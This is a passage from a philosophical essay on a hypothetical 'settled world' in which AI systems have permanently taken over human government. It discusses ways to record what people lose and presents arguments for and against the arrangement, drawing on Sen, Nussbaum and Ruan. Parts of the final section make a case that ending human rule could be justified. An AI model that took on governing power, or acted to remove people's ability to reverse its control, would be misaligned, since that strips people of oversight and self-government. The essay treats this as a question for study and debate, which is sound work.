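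Public debate remains free. Sen would want it to include people who have lived differently, but after the first generation there are none left. The debaters also know that they can't change the constitution, so they have little reason to study constitutions carefully.

The earlier cases were easier because when one check was unreliable, another could make up for it. A doctor could have examined the widows near Calcutta to check what they said about their health. Doctors could also examine people in the settled world and would find them in excellent health, but no medical test shows whether someone would have valued a share in government.

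### What could stand in for them

Before closing an option, a society could record what people want and how much they would give up for it. Researchers should ask before the closure becomes a public dispute, because people may overvalue a freedom that is under threat. They should also ask what people think of the likely outcome: "If your grandchildren were content and had no say in how they were governed, would you think things had gone well for them?"

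Later generations could use such a record to see what had changed, but not to settle who was right. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that keeps serving people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even after people have legitimately changed their minds. A record from 1750 would have included many sincere defences of slavery. Edelman and colleagues also use the example of slavery, arguing that a ranking of preferences without reasons makes its rejection look like an arbitrary change of taste. If the record also includes people's reasons, readers can examine them. They may find that an ancestor wanted self-government only because human rulers were so often corrupt, which would be no objection to rule by honest machines. Or they may find that she thought it shameful for adults to live under guardians, an objection that would apply even if the machines were honest.

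Keeping some communities outside the order would be more informative. They would need enough land and wealth to make the comparison fair, and adults on both sides would need to be free to move. But a separate community might build dangerous weapons, and its children would grow up without the machines' medicine because of their parents' choice. If the machines could abolish the community at any time, its members would also govern themselves only with the machines' permission. A large and secure outside community would be useful because it would keep the world from being fully closed.

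The closure could also happen in stages. If half the regions handed over power thirty years before the others, researchers could compare the two groups while there was still time to turn back. They could see whether people in the first regions lost interest in governing, and whether visitors from the other regions envied or pitied them. The comparison would be stronger if a lottery decided which regions went first.

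Finally, the systems that govern people could be separate from the systems that measure how people are doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single powerful system that maximises everyone's preferences would probably impose its creators' values. They prefer many AI systems, each following norms that people have negotiated for its role. Independent systems might also catch each other's errors. But where people can't reach agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow AI systems to follow norms that people *would* agree to. In the settled world, that raises the old question again, because the founders and their contented descendants would probably agree to different norms.

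These arrangements must all be set up before the closure, and afterwards they last only as long as the machines maintain them. They also give people knowledge but no power to act on it. Even if everyone on the mainland became convinced, from the archives and the islanders, that the closure had been a mistake, they could not undo it, and they might have been happier not knowing.

### The case for the settled world

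The settled world provides nearly everything on Nussbaum's list. The only thing people there clearly lack is control over their political surroundings, which is half of one of the list's ten entries. For most of history, most people had no political power either, and they couldn't count on seeing their children grow up. Someone who cares about capabilities should find it hard to prefer any past society to the settled world.

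Ruan writes that such abundance might shorten necessary work, extend health care and education, restore ecosystems, and give people more time for one another. Technology wouldn't guarantee these benefits. In Ruan's example, two firms install identical AI systems, and each halves the human hours needed per unit of output. One dismisses workers at short notice and makes the remaining jobs more intense, while the other shares the profits, shortens the working week and lets workers help redesign their tasks. The settled world gives people the security and leisure that the second firm's workers have, but not their say in how things are run.

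Every social order closes some options. A modern democracy deliberately stops people from owning slaves, fighting duels or inheriting a province. It also teaches children to approve, and nobody thinks they are worse off for not wanting slaves. So critics of a world arranged by AI can't object only that it ended human rule and that people came to approve. They have to show that human rule was worth more than the options its removal made possible. Defenders will say that ending human rule also ended wars and famines, which had closed every option for the people they killed.

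They can add that each citizen gave up very little, because one vote in an electorate of 50 million almost never decides anything. But together, voters can remove a government that has begun to harm them, and that power protects everything else on Nussbaum's list. In the settled world, people remain safe and well by stipulation, so they do not need this protection. Anyone deciding whether to enter such an order would not have that guarantee.

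Ruan uses the minimum standards for agency to judge new arrangements against the best available alternative, not to grade lives in the past. The standards may also seem too strict when applied to medieval peasants, since few could refuse their lord or leave his land, and it would be odd to conclude that hardly any of them flourished. A society that could build the settled world could perhaps have the same medicine and leisure while people kept the power to change the order. The case for removing that power would still be strong if keeping it meant frequent wars, but if it meant only slower decisions and more committee work, the misery of earlier centuries would not be a reason to give it up.
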